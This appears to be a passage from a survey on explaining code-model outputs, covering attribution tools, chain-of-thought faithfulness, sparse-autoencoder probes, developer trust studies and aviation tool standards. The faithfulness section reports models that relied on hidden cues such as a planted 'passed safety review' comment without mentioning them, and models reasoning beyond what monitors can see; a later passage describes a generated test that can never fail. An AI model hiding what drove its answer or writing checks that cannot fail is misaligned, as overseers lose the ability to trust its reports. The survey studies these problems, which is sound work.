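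ASTrust, an earlier tool by Palacio and colleagues, also uses the structure of programs. As Vitale and colleagues describe it, ASTrust attaches the model's confidence to parts of the syntax, so a developer could see that confidence was lower for the second condition in the brake function than for the first. This would help the developer decide where to look, provided that the model's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. Like CodeQ, ASTrust needs information that may not be available for a closed model.

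FeatureSHAP, developed by Vitale and colleagues, needs only the model's text output. Like TokenSHAP, it calculates Shapley values, but for whole requirements or statements. A splitter divides the input into these units. For a written prompt, the splitter is a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which must copy the text exactly, and the program checks that the pieces add up to the original. For code, a parser separates the function's header and its main statements. A modifier then deletes some units, and a comparator measures how similar the model's new output is to the original output. For generated code, the comparator uses CodeBLEU, which compares wording, syntax and data flow.

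Larger units make the calculation much faster. Vitale and colleagues used FeatureSHAP with GPT-4.1-nano to explain a piece of generated code in about 15 seconds, less than a third of the time TokenSHAP took, because FeatureSHAP needed only about seven altered prompts on average. But seven prompts cannot cover every combination of even four units, so the scores are approximations.

The scores also depend on how the splitter divides the prompt. When Vitale and colleagues ran it ten times on each prompt, it gave the same division every time for at least half of the prompts. For the least stable prompt, the most common division appeared only twice. A developer could therefore see different highlighting on a second run even though the generator had behaved the same way.

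To test whether FeatureSHAP ignores irrelevant text, Vitale and colleagues inserted a nonsensical sentence into each prompt, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves by sonar. They kept only the cases where the output was identical, so the inserted sentence should score zero. For code generated by GPT-4.1-nano, its average share of the total was 0.029 with FeatureSHAP, 0.102 with TokenSHAP and 0.180 with random scores.

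The test suits FeatureSHAP particularly well. FeatureSHAP's modifier can delete the whole added sentence, which restores the original prompt, and the test includes only cases where this leaves the output unchanged. TokenSHAP deletes individual tokens, leaving fragments of the sentence that may affect the output.

A harder version of the test used a requirement from another prompt as the irrelevant text. For comparison, Vitale and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to guess the scores from the prompt and the output, without running the generator on any altered prompts. For GPT-4.1-nano's code, the guesses gave the irrelevant requirement an average score of 0.014, against 0.025 for FeatureSHAP, but the difference was not statistically significant. FeatureSHAP did better than the guesses on code from the three Qwen models. Vitale and colleagues point out that GPT-5-mini could recognise the inserted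 text because it didn't fit the rest of the prompt. A method can therefore pass this test without measuring anything about the generator, and a good result shows only that the method avoids one kind of mistake.

Vitale and colleagues surveyed 37 people, a different group from the one that assessed CodeQ. They call the participants practitioners, but 27 were students and only seven worked in industry. Each participant rated explanations of three pieces of generated code and three code summaries. The median ratings for usefulness and faithfulness were mostly 4 out of 5. One participant liked how clearly the highlighting showed what the model had focused on. Another worried about mistakenly accepting code that did the highlighted things well but neglected the rest.

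The survey could not show whether that worry was justified, because it measured opinions, not how many errors people caught. Vitale and colleagues also did not choose the examples based on whether the output was right.

### Written reasons

Most developers who use a code model today get their explanations as prose. Current models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a developer can also ask for reasons afterwards. Both work with closed models and require no special tool. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) describes written reasoning as a core mechanism behind the strong coding performance of current models, so models often produce this text even when nobody wants an explanation.

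Prose can also express things that highlighting can't. A detector might write, "A request of 101 passes both tests and comes out unchanged." The engineer can check this in seconds by running the function with 101. She doesn't need to know whether the sentence describes how the detector reached its verdict, because the claim is about the code, and running the code confirms it. Written reasons are most useful when they lead to a check like this.

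Current models can often write such reasons well. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) reports a manual evaluation in which Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations received full marks in 93.6% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash's in 81.9%. GPT-5 Mini's explanations got a zero for correctness in 6.1% of cases. Models that were worse at detecting vulnerabilities were generally also worse at explaining them.

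In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found many more faults in the reasoning behind language models' verdicts on vulnerable code. They used real vulnerabilities of 149 types, for which they had prepared chains of evidence. Of the correct verdicts, 30.3% rested on reasoning that was made up or got the cause wrong. In 400 examples from ten models, they identified 12 kinds of failure, of which the most common were misunderstandings of the code and logical errors. The two studies used different models and standards, so their figures are not directly comparable.

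The result matters to a team that judges a detector by its record. Suppose the detector flags the brake function and gives the reason "a negative request is returned unchanged". The reason is false, since the first test handles negative requests, but the verdict is right because the function has another fault. In a log of verdicts alone, this would count as a success. If a third of the successes were like this, the detector would probably do worse on new code than its record suggests. The team would find the problem by reading the reasons for a sample of correct verdicts, even without knowing whether those reasons were faithful.

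Lu and colleagues also trained models to write better reasons. Their method, DAGVUL, has the model set out its reasoning as a graph in which each step depends on earlier ones, and rewards steps that agree with what the program does. It raised the F1 score for reasoning by an average of 13.3% over other approaches.

A false reason can still be faithful to how the detector reached its verdict. If the detector flagged the brake function because it overlooked the first test, its explanation misdescribes the code but correctly gives the cause of the flag. The opposite also happens, as when the detector correctly describes the two comparisons but its verdict depended on the function's name. An engineer who wants to rely on verdicts without checking them needs to know how often this happens, and she can't find out by checking the reasons against the code.

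Planting a hint in the prompt can test whether a model's written reasoning reports what influenced its answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models relied on hidden cues in the prompt but left them out of their reasoning. Chen and colleagues later found that more advanced reasoning models also seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers. For a model that reviews code, the hint could be a comment such as `/* passed safety review */`. If adding the comment changes the verdict on a faulty function from "defective" to "sound", but the reasoning discusses only the function's comparisons, the explanation has left out what changed the verdict.

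*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains this failure by the path that information takes. In faithful reasoning, whatever matters for the answer passes from the prompt into the written text and from there to the answer. In the example, the comment affected the verdict without passing through the text. The paper sets out three properties to test:

- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning determines the answer.
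- **Completeness:** the reasoning includes everything in the prompt that affects the answer.
- **Necessity:** altering the reasoning changes the answer.

An explanation that omits the comment is incomplete. If the verdict stays the same no matter what the researchers write in place of the reasoning, the reasoning was not necessary, and the model may have reached its answer directly from the prompt.

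*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether a model needs its written reasoning to reach its answer by changing a step and letting the model continue. In one example, someone has five apples and buys three more, but the step is changed so that she buys seven. The model may ignore the change and answer 8, correct it and answer 8, or continue from it and answer 12. Only in the last case does the answer clearly depend on the written step. The paper finds that the difficulty of the task affects how much the reasoning matters, so a result from easy problems may not apply to hard ones.

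*Breaking the Chain* (2026) applies the same idea to code. A model has to predict what a short Python program returns, and keeps a record of the variables' values as it goes. The researchers then change a value in a correct record to see whether the answer changes to match, or correct a wrong record to see whether the answer improves. Programs suit this test because each altered record has exactly one correct continuation. For the brake function, a model might write that the request is 120 and the result is therefore 100. If a researcher changes the recorded request to 90, a model that relies on the record should answer 90.

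A model might instead go back to the question, where the request was 120, and answer 100. A score based only on whether the answer followed the record would make this model look unfaithful, although it did what an engineer would want. Someone therefore needs to read how the model continued as well as its answer. *Breaking the Chain* also found that stronger instructions in the prompt made only small differences, which varied from model to model.

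*Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that asking a model to explain itself does not ensure a faithful explanation, and considers this a fundamental obstacle in life-critical fields. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the request can itself change the decision. If a detector passes the brake function when asked for a verdict alone but flags it when asked for a verdict with reasons, the reasons can't explain the first verdict. The paper also questions whether existing tests of faithfulness work for such explanations, because even adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can make a model less accurate.

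*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be more consistent, describes a more practical test, which is to change the factors given as decisive in the model's reasoning and check whether the model behaves as the reasoning implies. If the detector flagged the brake function because of the comparison with 101, it should not flag a version that compares with 100. The engineer could run this test on many functions with planted faults, using only the model's text output. She would learn how well the reasons predict the detector's behaviour, which she needs to know before leaving any code unchecked. *Position* suggests that developers could also train models to pass such tests. Even then, a good result would apply only to the kinds of change the team had tried.

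*Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* notes that a slight change to the prompt may also change a model's reasoning, affecting every later step. An agent may then explain the same change to the same file differently on different days. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) and *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) report that models are becoming more able to reason without writing it down, so visible reasoning may also become less informative over time.

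### Looking inside the model

A model's written explanation may leave out what mattered, so one option is to examine the calculations that produced it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) does this to find mismatches between a model's written reasoning and its internal workings. Most research on the internals of code models has more basic aims, such as learning what a model represents about a program.

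The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a property of the code from the model's internal numbers. In *DeepCodeProbe*, Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024) used probes to study models that find duplicated code or write summaries and comments. They converted each program's syntax tree, a diagram of how its parts fit together, into lists of numbers that could be converted back into the tree. If a probe can predict those lists from the model's internal numbers, the model must have kept the information about the syntax. The small models they studied had captured some abstract syntax relevant to their tasks, but not the full syntax of the language. Making the models larger helped somewhat, but it also slowed training and increased overfitting to the training examples.

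Probes have to be much smaller than the models they examine, because a powerful probe could work out the syntax itself. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present in the model. A detector's internal numbers might encode that the second test in the brake function compares the request with 101, while its verdict depends on the name `limit_brake_request`. To find out what the verdict depends on, researchers have to change something and observe the effect.

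Palacio and colleagues designed doCode for this purpose. According to Vitale and colleagues, it uses causal inference to estimate how properties of the code affect a model's predictions, and it has shown that predictions are sensitive to differences in syntax. It also deals with confounding, in which a third factor creates a misleading association. If a model makes fewer mistakes on functions with comments, the comments may be helping it, or the commented functions may simply be easier. Comparing the same functions with and without comments tells these explanations apart. This can establish what a model responds to on average, but the engineer would still need to test whether it held for her brake function.

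Researchers can also change the internal numbers directly, but first they need to know which numbers to change. That is difficult because a single neuron may respond to Python syntax, academic citations and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to untangle this mixture. It converts the model's list of numbers into a much longer list in which nearly all entries are zero, and then has to reconstruct the original list. Its training minimises

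```
reconstruction error + λ × number of non-zero entries
```

where λ sets how strongly the training favours zeros. Each entry of the longer list is a feature, and the hope is that each feature stands for one thing that a person can recognise.

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that indicate whether code will be correct. They gave Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, short Python exercises with three tests each, and counted an answer as correct if it passed all three. They recorded the features at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote any code, and searched all 26 layers for the feature that differed most between exercises the model later failed and those it solved. They then used this feature to flag likely failures on other exercises.

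The alarm had an F1 score of 0.821. It caught 98.5% of the failures, and 70.3% of the answers it flagged were wrong. Tahimic and Cheng call this reliable error detection and suggest using it to flag code for review. But the model solved only 29.9% of the exercises, so about 70.1% of its answers were wrong. An alarm that flagged every answer would catch all the failures and be right about 70.1% of the time, for an F1 score of about 0.82. The figures imply that the alarm flagged around 98% of all answers, so it barely separated wrong answers from correct ones.

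The feature also looks weak on a measure that doesn't depend on how common failures are. In randomly chosen pairs of one wrong and one right answer, it was higher for the wrong answer only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The F1 score rose to 0.986 when Tahimic and Cheng made the model choose its tokens more randomly, probably because more of the answers were wrong, which raises the score for flagging every answer even further.

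Because the feature comes from the end of the prompt, before any code exists, it can't respond to a mistake in the code, and a more accurate alarm would have the same limit. At best, the alarm could warn that the model often makes mistakes on requests like the one for a brake function, but it could not point to the 101.

Tahimic and Cheng then tested whether features affect the code. They took a feature that had been active mainly before correct answers and added its numbers to the model's calculations while it was writing, a technique known as steering. In one exercise, the model had to write a function that counts how often each character appears in a text. Its function gave every character a count of zero without steering but counted them correctly with it.

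Overall, steering corrected 4.04% of the wrong answers and broke 14.66% of the right ones. At the model's original success rate, that is about 28 answers corrected and 44 broken per 1,000 exercises. Tahimic and Cheng recommend steering only when the alarm signals a likely mistake, but the alarm flagged almost everything, so this would hardly reduce the number of broken answers.

In another experiment, researchers altered the model's weights so that it could no longer produce this feature. This caused 83.6% of the previously correct answers to fail, compared with 19.0% when they removed an unrelated feature. The result is strong evidence that the feature affects the model's answers, and no attribution score can provide such evidence by itself. It is less clear what the feature represents, because the altered model often wrote only comments or nothing at all. The model may need the feature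 to write any code, right or wrong.

Another experiment had better headline results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B to distinguish faulty Java functions from their repaired versions. The highest F1 score across three datasets was 0.89, better than that of models they had fine-tuned for the task. That dataset contained 90 pairs of functions, a fifth of them for testing, so the score is based on about 36 functions. On another dataset, the best score was 0.67, about the same as flagging every function would score, since half were faulty.

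Melo and colleagues also show a feature of GPT-2 Small responding to the parts of a function that join pieces of a database address, where the fault was an unnecessary slash. The display looks much like token highlighting, and it is similarly unclear whether the highlighted parts are the ones that mattered. They warn that their features may reflect superficial patterns. Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders produced features that seemed about as interpretable for a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing, as for a trained one. A sensible label for a feature is therefore not enough to show that the model has learned the corresponding idea.

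Other negative results come from research on subjects other than code. Melo and colleagues report that Chaudhary and Geiger found such features worse than individual neurons at separating geographical facts, and that Farrell and colleagues found them less effective than conventional methods for removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that an autoencoder learns incorrect features when the limit on how many can be active at once is poorly chosen. Melo and colleagues think researchers have published few negative results, which makes it hard to tell whether the method is about to prove useful or has been oversold.

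All this work requires access to the model's internal numbers, and usually an autoencoder trained for that particular model. Both are available for Gemma, but a team that uses a vendor's coding agent has neither. The vendor could do the analysis but would have to repeat at least some of it for each new version. Tahimic and Cheng found that their features still had some effect after further training turned Gemma into a chat model, but steering corrected only 2.93% of the chat model's wrong answers.

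## Do explanations help developers trust the right outputs?

An explanation that is wrong about how a model works could still help people make better decisions. The highlighting imagined by Jacovi and Goldberg helped because it looked different when the model was wrong. Researchers can test for this benefit without settling whether the explanation is faithful, but they need to include both right and wrong outputs. If the detector passes ten functions and two of them are faulty, a helpful explanation leads engineers to accept the eight sound ones and question the other two.

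### A code reviewer that was always right

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 people reviewed nine changes to a public collection of Python programs. Sixteen worked as developers and eight were students. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, recommended accepting or rejecting each change, and the participants then made their own decisions.

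Each participant reviewed three changes with only the recommendation and no explanation. Another three came with a moderate explanation, a list of review comments giving the model's reasons. The last three had a full explanation, which added highlighting on the code. Hovering over a highlight opened a longer account of how that code led to a comment and how the comment affected the recommendation. After each set of three, participants answered a questionnaire about their trust in the system.

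| | No explanation | Moderate | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Decisions that agreed with the AI | 67% | 89% | 77% |
| Average time per change | 164 seconds | 148 seconds | 166 seconds |

Gao and colleagues compared the conditions in pairs and applied the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison when there are several. Only two differences remained significant. Participants trusted the system more with full explanations than with none, and they agreed with it more often with moderate explanations than with none. The drop in agreement from 89% to 77% was not significant after the correction, but if the drop is real, more detail may have given people more to object to. The differences in time were not significant either.

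On the seven-item questionnaire, participants' confidence in the system and their ratings of its reliability varied significantly with the amount of explanation. Their ratings of how predictable its outputs were and their belief that relying on it would give them the right answers did not vary significantly. An engineer deciding whether to skip a review would care most about those last two measures.

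The study's main limit is that all nine recommendations matched the project's actual decisions. Always following the AI would have earned a perfect score, so anything that made participants more compliant also made them more accurate. The review comments may have helped them understand the code, or may only have made the recommendations sound convincing. Either effect would raise agreement with good advice, but understanding the code would lower agreement with bad advice, while a more convincing recommendation would raise it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether explanations help people catch a wrong recommendation.

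The trust scores also can't show whether trust was calibrated, because the system's reliability never changed. One participant noticed that the AI's argument didn't seem to fit its recommendation to reject a change, and accepted the change. A team would want that kind of scrutiny from a reviewer, but here it led to a decision that differed from the project's. All the responses that expressed disagreement with the AI's reasoning, or uncertainty about it, came from the condition with full explanations. If some recommendations had been wrong, this scrutiny might have helped participants catch them.

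The random assignment was also flawed, because the program that shuffled the sets of changes made some pairings of changes and explanations more likely than others. Each participant still got one easy, one medium and one hard change in every condition, but part of the difference between conditions may come from the changes themselves. Unlike engineers who depend on a detector's output, participants had nothing to lose by accepting bad code.

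Many participants probably didn't read everything. The comments averaged 320 words per change, and the longer explanations added another 473. At a typical speed of about 240 words a minute, reading both would take more than three minutes, not counting time to look at the code. Participants with full explanations spent less than three minutes on average. Some of the extra trust may therefore have come just from seeing that there was an explanation.

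### What a better experiment would measure

Gao and colleagues propose a follow-up study with a two-by-three design, which would test each of the three amounts of explanation with both correct and flawed recommendations. This would need more participants. The original study had 102 decisions for each amount of explanation, so an even split would leave only 51 in each of the six groups.

The effect of explanations on agreement with flawed recommendations needs to be measured separately from their effect on agreement with correct ones, because an overall accuracy figure could hide a dangerous effect. In the table below, the first row comes from the study and the second is invented. The third assumes that one recommendation in ten is flawed and that every flawed recommendation is to accept a faulty change.

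| | No explanation | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct recommendations | 67% | 89% |
| Agreement with flawed recommendations | 40% | 62% |
| Correct decisions overall | 66% | 84% |

Here the explanations make reviewers much more accurate overall, but they also raise the share of faulty changes that reviewers accept from 40% to 62%. A team working on a website might accept that trade-off. For brake software, the second row matters far more than the third, because accepting a faulty function could kill someone, while rejecting a sound one wastes some time.

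The experimenters would also have to choose how often the AI is wrong. If half its recommendations were flawed, participants would probably notice and start doubting all of them. A good detector makes few mistakes, and people may be worse at catching rare ones.

### What developers say they want

In surveys, many developers say they want explanations. In *Practitioners’ Perceptions of the Goals and Visual Explanations of Defect Prediction Models*, Jiarpakdee, Tantithamthavorn and Grundy showed 50 practitioners charts from eight techniques for explaining models that predict which files will have defects. Respondents liked LIME best for explaining a single prediction, and 66% to 78% rated it positively for usefulness, insight and quality. A LIME chart might show that a file's length of more than 100 lines contributed 40% towards the prediction of a defect.

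The respondents rated charts and did not have to decide whether a prediction was right. Some of their comments were about effort. One respondent found LIME easy to understand but commented that it was "too large and too tired to read 10 charts for 10 files". The same person liked Anchor, a technique that gives a short rule instead of a chart.

Demand for explanations looks weaker when developers can name anything that would increase their trust. *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (Noller, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 103 practitioners about tools that fix bugs automatically. Asked in an open question what else would increase their trust in a fix, 17 mentioned thorough checking with tests and analysis tools, 10 mentioned inspecting the fix themselves, and 8 mentioned an explanation. When the survey offered specific kinds of evidence, 93% said additional test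 cases would increase their trust, and 76% said the same of figures showing how much of the code the tests had run. To check a fix, 85% wanted to know where the tool had located the fault and the repair. Noller and colleagues conclude that full trust still requires a person to review the fix.

The things people say would increase their trust do not always justify it. In the second half of the study, the tool Fix2Fit had an hour to fix each of 60 real defects. It produced fixes that passed the tests for 14 of them, but its first ten fixes included a correct one for only 2. A developer who trusted a fix because it passed the tests would usually have been wrong.

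Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, are closer to safety-critical software in that they often control large sums of money and can't be corrected once they are in use. In *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?*, Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali (2026) surveyed 150 smart contract developers and auditors about tools that look for vulnerabilities. A lack of clear explanations was a barrier to trust for 65%, which is good evidence that explanations matter to people with a lot at stake. False alarms were a barrier for 70%, and poor integration with their other tools for 71%.

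Most of these analysers are conventional programs, so the opacity of neural networks can't explain the complaint. The respondents wanted help in acting on a warning: 82% wanted brief explanations with a suggested fix and 78% wanted an exact location, while only 17% wanted explanations tailored to the context. Abdelaziz and colleagues also ran six analysers on 653 real contracts and found false-alarm rates of up to 32.6%. A clear explanation might help a developer dismiss a false alarm faster, but it could also make the false alarm more believable.

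### When developers trust code because it came with an explanation

In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), 159 developers, mostly freelancers, wrote the login and link-management functions of a small website. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. Afterwards, the Gemini users described in their own words why they had trusted its suggestions. Twelve named its informative explanations, 41 said they could assess the suggestions with their own knowledge or other sources, and 17 said the suggestions mostly worked.

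One of the twelve participants trusted the code because Gemini had explained it properly and added comments. The same person found an explanation about passwords unconvincing, because the risk of trusting wrong code there was "very high". That distinction is sensible, but making it requires knowing which code is risky. Another participant trusted Gemini because they didn't know enough about security to recognise insecure code.

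The researchers scored each working submission from 0 to 5 for security. The averages were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, and the differences were not significant. About 95% of the working submissions made with Gemini, and about the same share of those made without AI, lacked protection against forged requests, a well-known attack in which another site makes a user's browser send a command. Jost and colleagues did not vary the explanations or compare the scores of the twelve developers who trusted them with those of the rest, so the twelve may have trusted good code. The study does show that developers treat explanations as a reason for trust in everyday work, including on security tasks where most of them miss serious problems.

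A smaller study suggests that developers don't adjust their trust to the stakes. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them use Gemini on security-related tasks. The engineers gave routine template code and security-critical code similar levels of trust. None of those in the coding sessions mentioned security requirements in their first prompt, even those who had just described the relevant dangers in the interview.

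### Highlighting where the mistakes are

Marking the output tokens most likely to be wrong is closer to what a reviewer needs than marking the input tokens that influenced the model. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested two ways of choosing those output tokens with 30 programmers at a large technology company. The participants had to correct three short Python solutions written by Codex, an early OpenAI code generator. All three contained mistakes, so this experiment was the reverse of the code review study. It can show whether highlighting helps people find faults, but not whether it leads them to accept good code.

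The simpler kind of highlighting marked tokens to which Codex had given a low probability. TokenScope also displays token probabilities. Low probability is a poor guide to mistakes, because when many names would suit a variable, the model will give each of them a low probability. Many highlights fell on correct words such as `class`, `if` and `return`.

For the other kind, the researchers had six programmers correct each of the same solutions, then highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. Both methods marked about 200 characters in total.

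| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a limit of 10 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Participants were significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with low-probability tokens highlighted. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed were not significant. The time limit makes the results harder to interpret because it cut off 70% of attempts in each of the two slower conditions and 44% in the likely-edits condition.

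The participants followed the highlights selectively. They changed or removed 65% of the tokens highlighted as likely edits, compared with 47% of the same tokens when they were not highlighted. For the low-probability tokens, the figures were 26% and 23%, so highlighting them hardly affected what people did. One participant found these highlights so numerous that they became noise.

In a task that asked for a number in base 7, the solution added an unnecessary "0" to every result, and the likely-edit display highlighted only that. Deleting it made the code pass all the tests but left it wrong in one special case. Three of the nine people with this display submitted the incomplete correction, as did three of the ten with low-probability highlights and two of the eleven with no highlights. The three with the likely-edit display submitted it after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 minutes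 for those with low-probability highlights and 7.5 for those with none. Vasconcelos and colleagues see this as a possible sign of over-reliance, although a result from three people is only a hint. The danger is plausible, since a display that marks one mistake may lead developers to assume that the unmarked code is fine.

The better display was also a best case, because it relied on corrections that programmers had already made to the same code. Once six programmers have corrected the brake function, a highlight is no longer needed to find the 101. A practical tool would have to predict edits from records of how developers changed other code, and might do worse.

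### What happens when the advice is wrong

Some experiments have deliberately given developers bad code. Bappy and colleagues describe one by Serafini and colleagues, who made ChatGPT's answers insecure. Developers often trusted the answers, including one that suggested hashing with MD5, an outdated method. Prompts and guidelines about security reduced the use of insecure code. Jost and colleagues describe another experiment, by Oh and colleagues, in which 30 professionals were more likely to write insecure code if someone had tampered with their AI tool. Both experiments show that developers can accept wrong outputs. As described, however, neither isolates the effect of explaining an output, because the first tested security prompts and guidelines, and the second tested a compromised tool.

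The best evidence on this question comes from outside programming. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out that many earlier studies found people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice, but that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake were 51% accurate alone and 75% accurate with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 87% accurate. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have improved their results. The code review study has the same weakness in an extreme form, because its AI was always right.

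Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their experiments involved 1,626 users and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for Amazon book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation. This could be LIME's highlighting of influential words for the reviews, and was a short written argument for the logic questions.

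On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% with LIME's highlighting for the recommended answer. The explanations made no significant difference on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the recommended answer led people to accept the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. This made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out in the averages.

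The Amazon reviews were an exception, with explanations improving people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that most people could judge correctly on their own. Participants learned the right answer after each review, so they may have seen the AI make obvious mistakes and become more careful.

Highlighting can mislead even if the marked words influenced the model. One of the reviews, for example, opens with praise and ends with criticism. Someone who sees only the praise highlighted, next to a recommendation of "positive", could easily stop reading after the first sentence. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers. This seemed to reduce over-reliance in a pilot study, but it did not significantly improve overall accuracy in the main experiment.

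### The cost of checking

Other experiments were more encouraging. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) treats over-reliance as partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. When the task was harder, people used the explanations and relied less on wrong advice than people who saw only the AI's predictions. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and over-reliance rose. A bonus for correct answers reduced over-reliance.

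The two sets of findings fit together if an explanation can do two different things. A person who weighs costs and benefits will check an output when

```
estimated chance of a mistake × cost of missing it > cost of checking
```

Suppose the engineer thinks the detector is wrong about one function in 20, a missed fault would mean five hours of extra work later, and a review takes 30 minutes. She expects skipping the review to add an average of 15 minutes of later work (300 minutes divided by 20), so she skips it. If an explanation lets her check the verdict in five minutes, checking becomes worthwhile. But if a convincing display also makes her think the detector is wrong only once in 100 times, her estimate of the extra work falls to three minutes and she skips even the short check, although the detector is no more reliable than before.

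LIME's highlighting probably mostly gave participants a reason to agree with the model, and saved them little effort in checking it. Participants took about 17 seconds per review, and a few highlighted words can't settle whether a review is positive overall, so anyone who wanted to be sure still had to read it. An explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes a wrong output easier to recognise.

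The person who decides must also bear the consequences of missing a mistake. The engineer's five hours do not include the injury to a driver. The effect of the bonus suggests that people check more when they have more at stake, so engineers who must defend their decisions to an assessor may rely less on wrong advice than these participants did. This is a guess, because the experiments recruited crowd workers, students and general software developers, and none showed safety engineers a wrong verdict.

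Token highlighting saves the most effort when a detector raises an alert. If the detector flags a 300-line function and highlights two lines, the engineer can start with those two. She can often tell whether they are faulty, and if the highlighting is wrong, she loses a few minutes. Most of the smart contract developers asked for this kind of help.

Highlighting is much less useful when a detector passes a function, because the engineer then has to check all the code, including the parts without highlights. If the detector passed a faulty function because it gave too little weight to the faulty line, a faithful display will leave that line unmarked and draw her attention elsewhere. In the brake function, the highlighting covers the faulty comparison, but she still has to work out what happens to a request of 101. That takes about as long as it would without highlighting, and the display has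 already given her the impression that the detector relied on the right code.

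## What do safety standards ask of a software tool?

An engineer who lets the detector's verdict replace her review has to justify this to an assessor, who works from a safety standard. The standards for aircraft and cars have rules for software tools, because engineers have long depended on compilers, test tools and programs that turn diagrams into code. These rules depend mainly on how a team uses a tool's output, and for most tools they don't require anyone to show how the tool works inside.

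### When an aircraft tool needs qualification

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, and a companion document, DO-330, covers tools. The US standards body RTCA published both in December 2011. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) accepts them as one way to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. A manufacturer may propose another way, but it must be equally safe and EASA must approve it.

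Under DO-178C, a team must qualify a tool if it uses the tool to eliminate, reduce or automate one of the standard's processes and does not verify the tool's output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informal paper from a user group of the bodies behind the standard, lists the cases where a tool needs no qualification. A tool that plays no part in showing compliance needs none. A tool that could put an error into the software needs none if the team verifies its output independently of the tool. Compilers usually fall into this group because the team tests the compiled program. A tool that could only miss an error needs none if the team independently verifies its output, including the check that the tool was supposed to spare the team.

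This independence is easily lost when the same code model writes both the code and the tests. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, describes a generated test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test got its expected answer by calling the function it was testing, so it could never fail. A test of the brake function written this way would compare 101 with 101 and pass.

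If a tool does need qualification, the amount of work depends on how much harm the software could do and on what the tool is for. DO-178C sorts software into levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where it would be a minor problem. (Level E is for software with no effect on safety.) Cofer (2015), in *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, sets out the three criteria for tools:

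1. The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error.
2. The tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the team also uses the result to justify dropping or reducing some other activity.
3. The tool automates a check and could miss an error, but the team uses the result only for that check.

Together, the software level and the criterion determine the tool qualification level, or TQL, where TQL-1 is the strictest:

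| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the team also drops other work (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no other work dropped (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Qualifying a tool takes much more work at TQL-1, which has 76 objectives, than at TQL-5, which has 14. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, most tools are at TQL-5. Its example of a TQL-1 tool is a program that generates level A source code from diagrams when nobody reviews the code against the diagrams.

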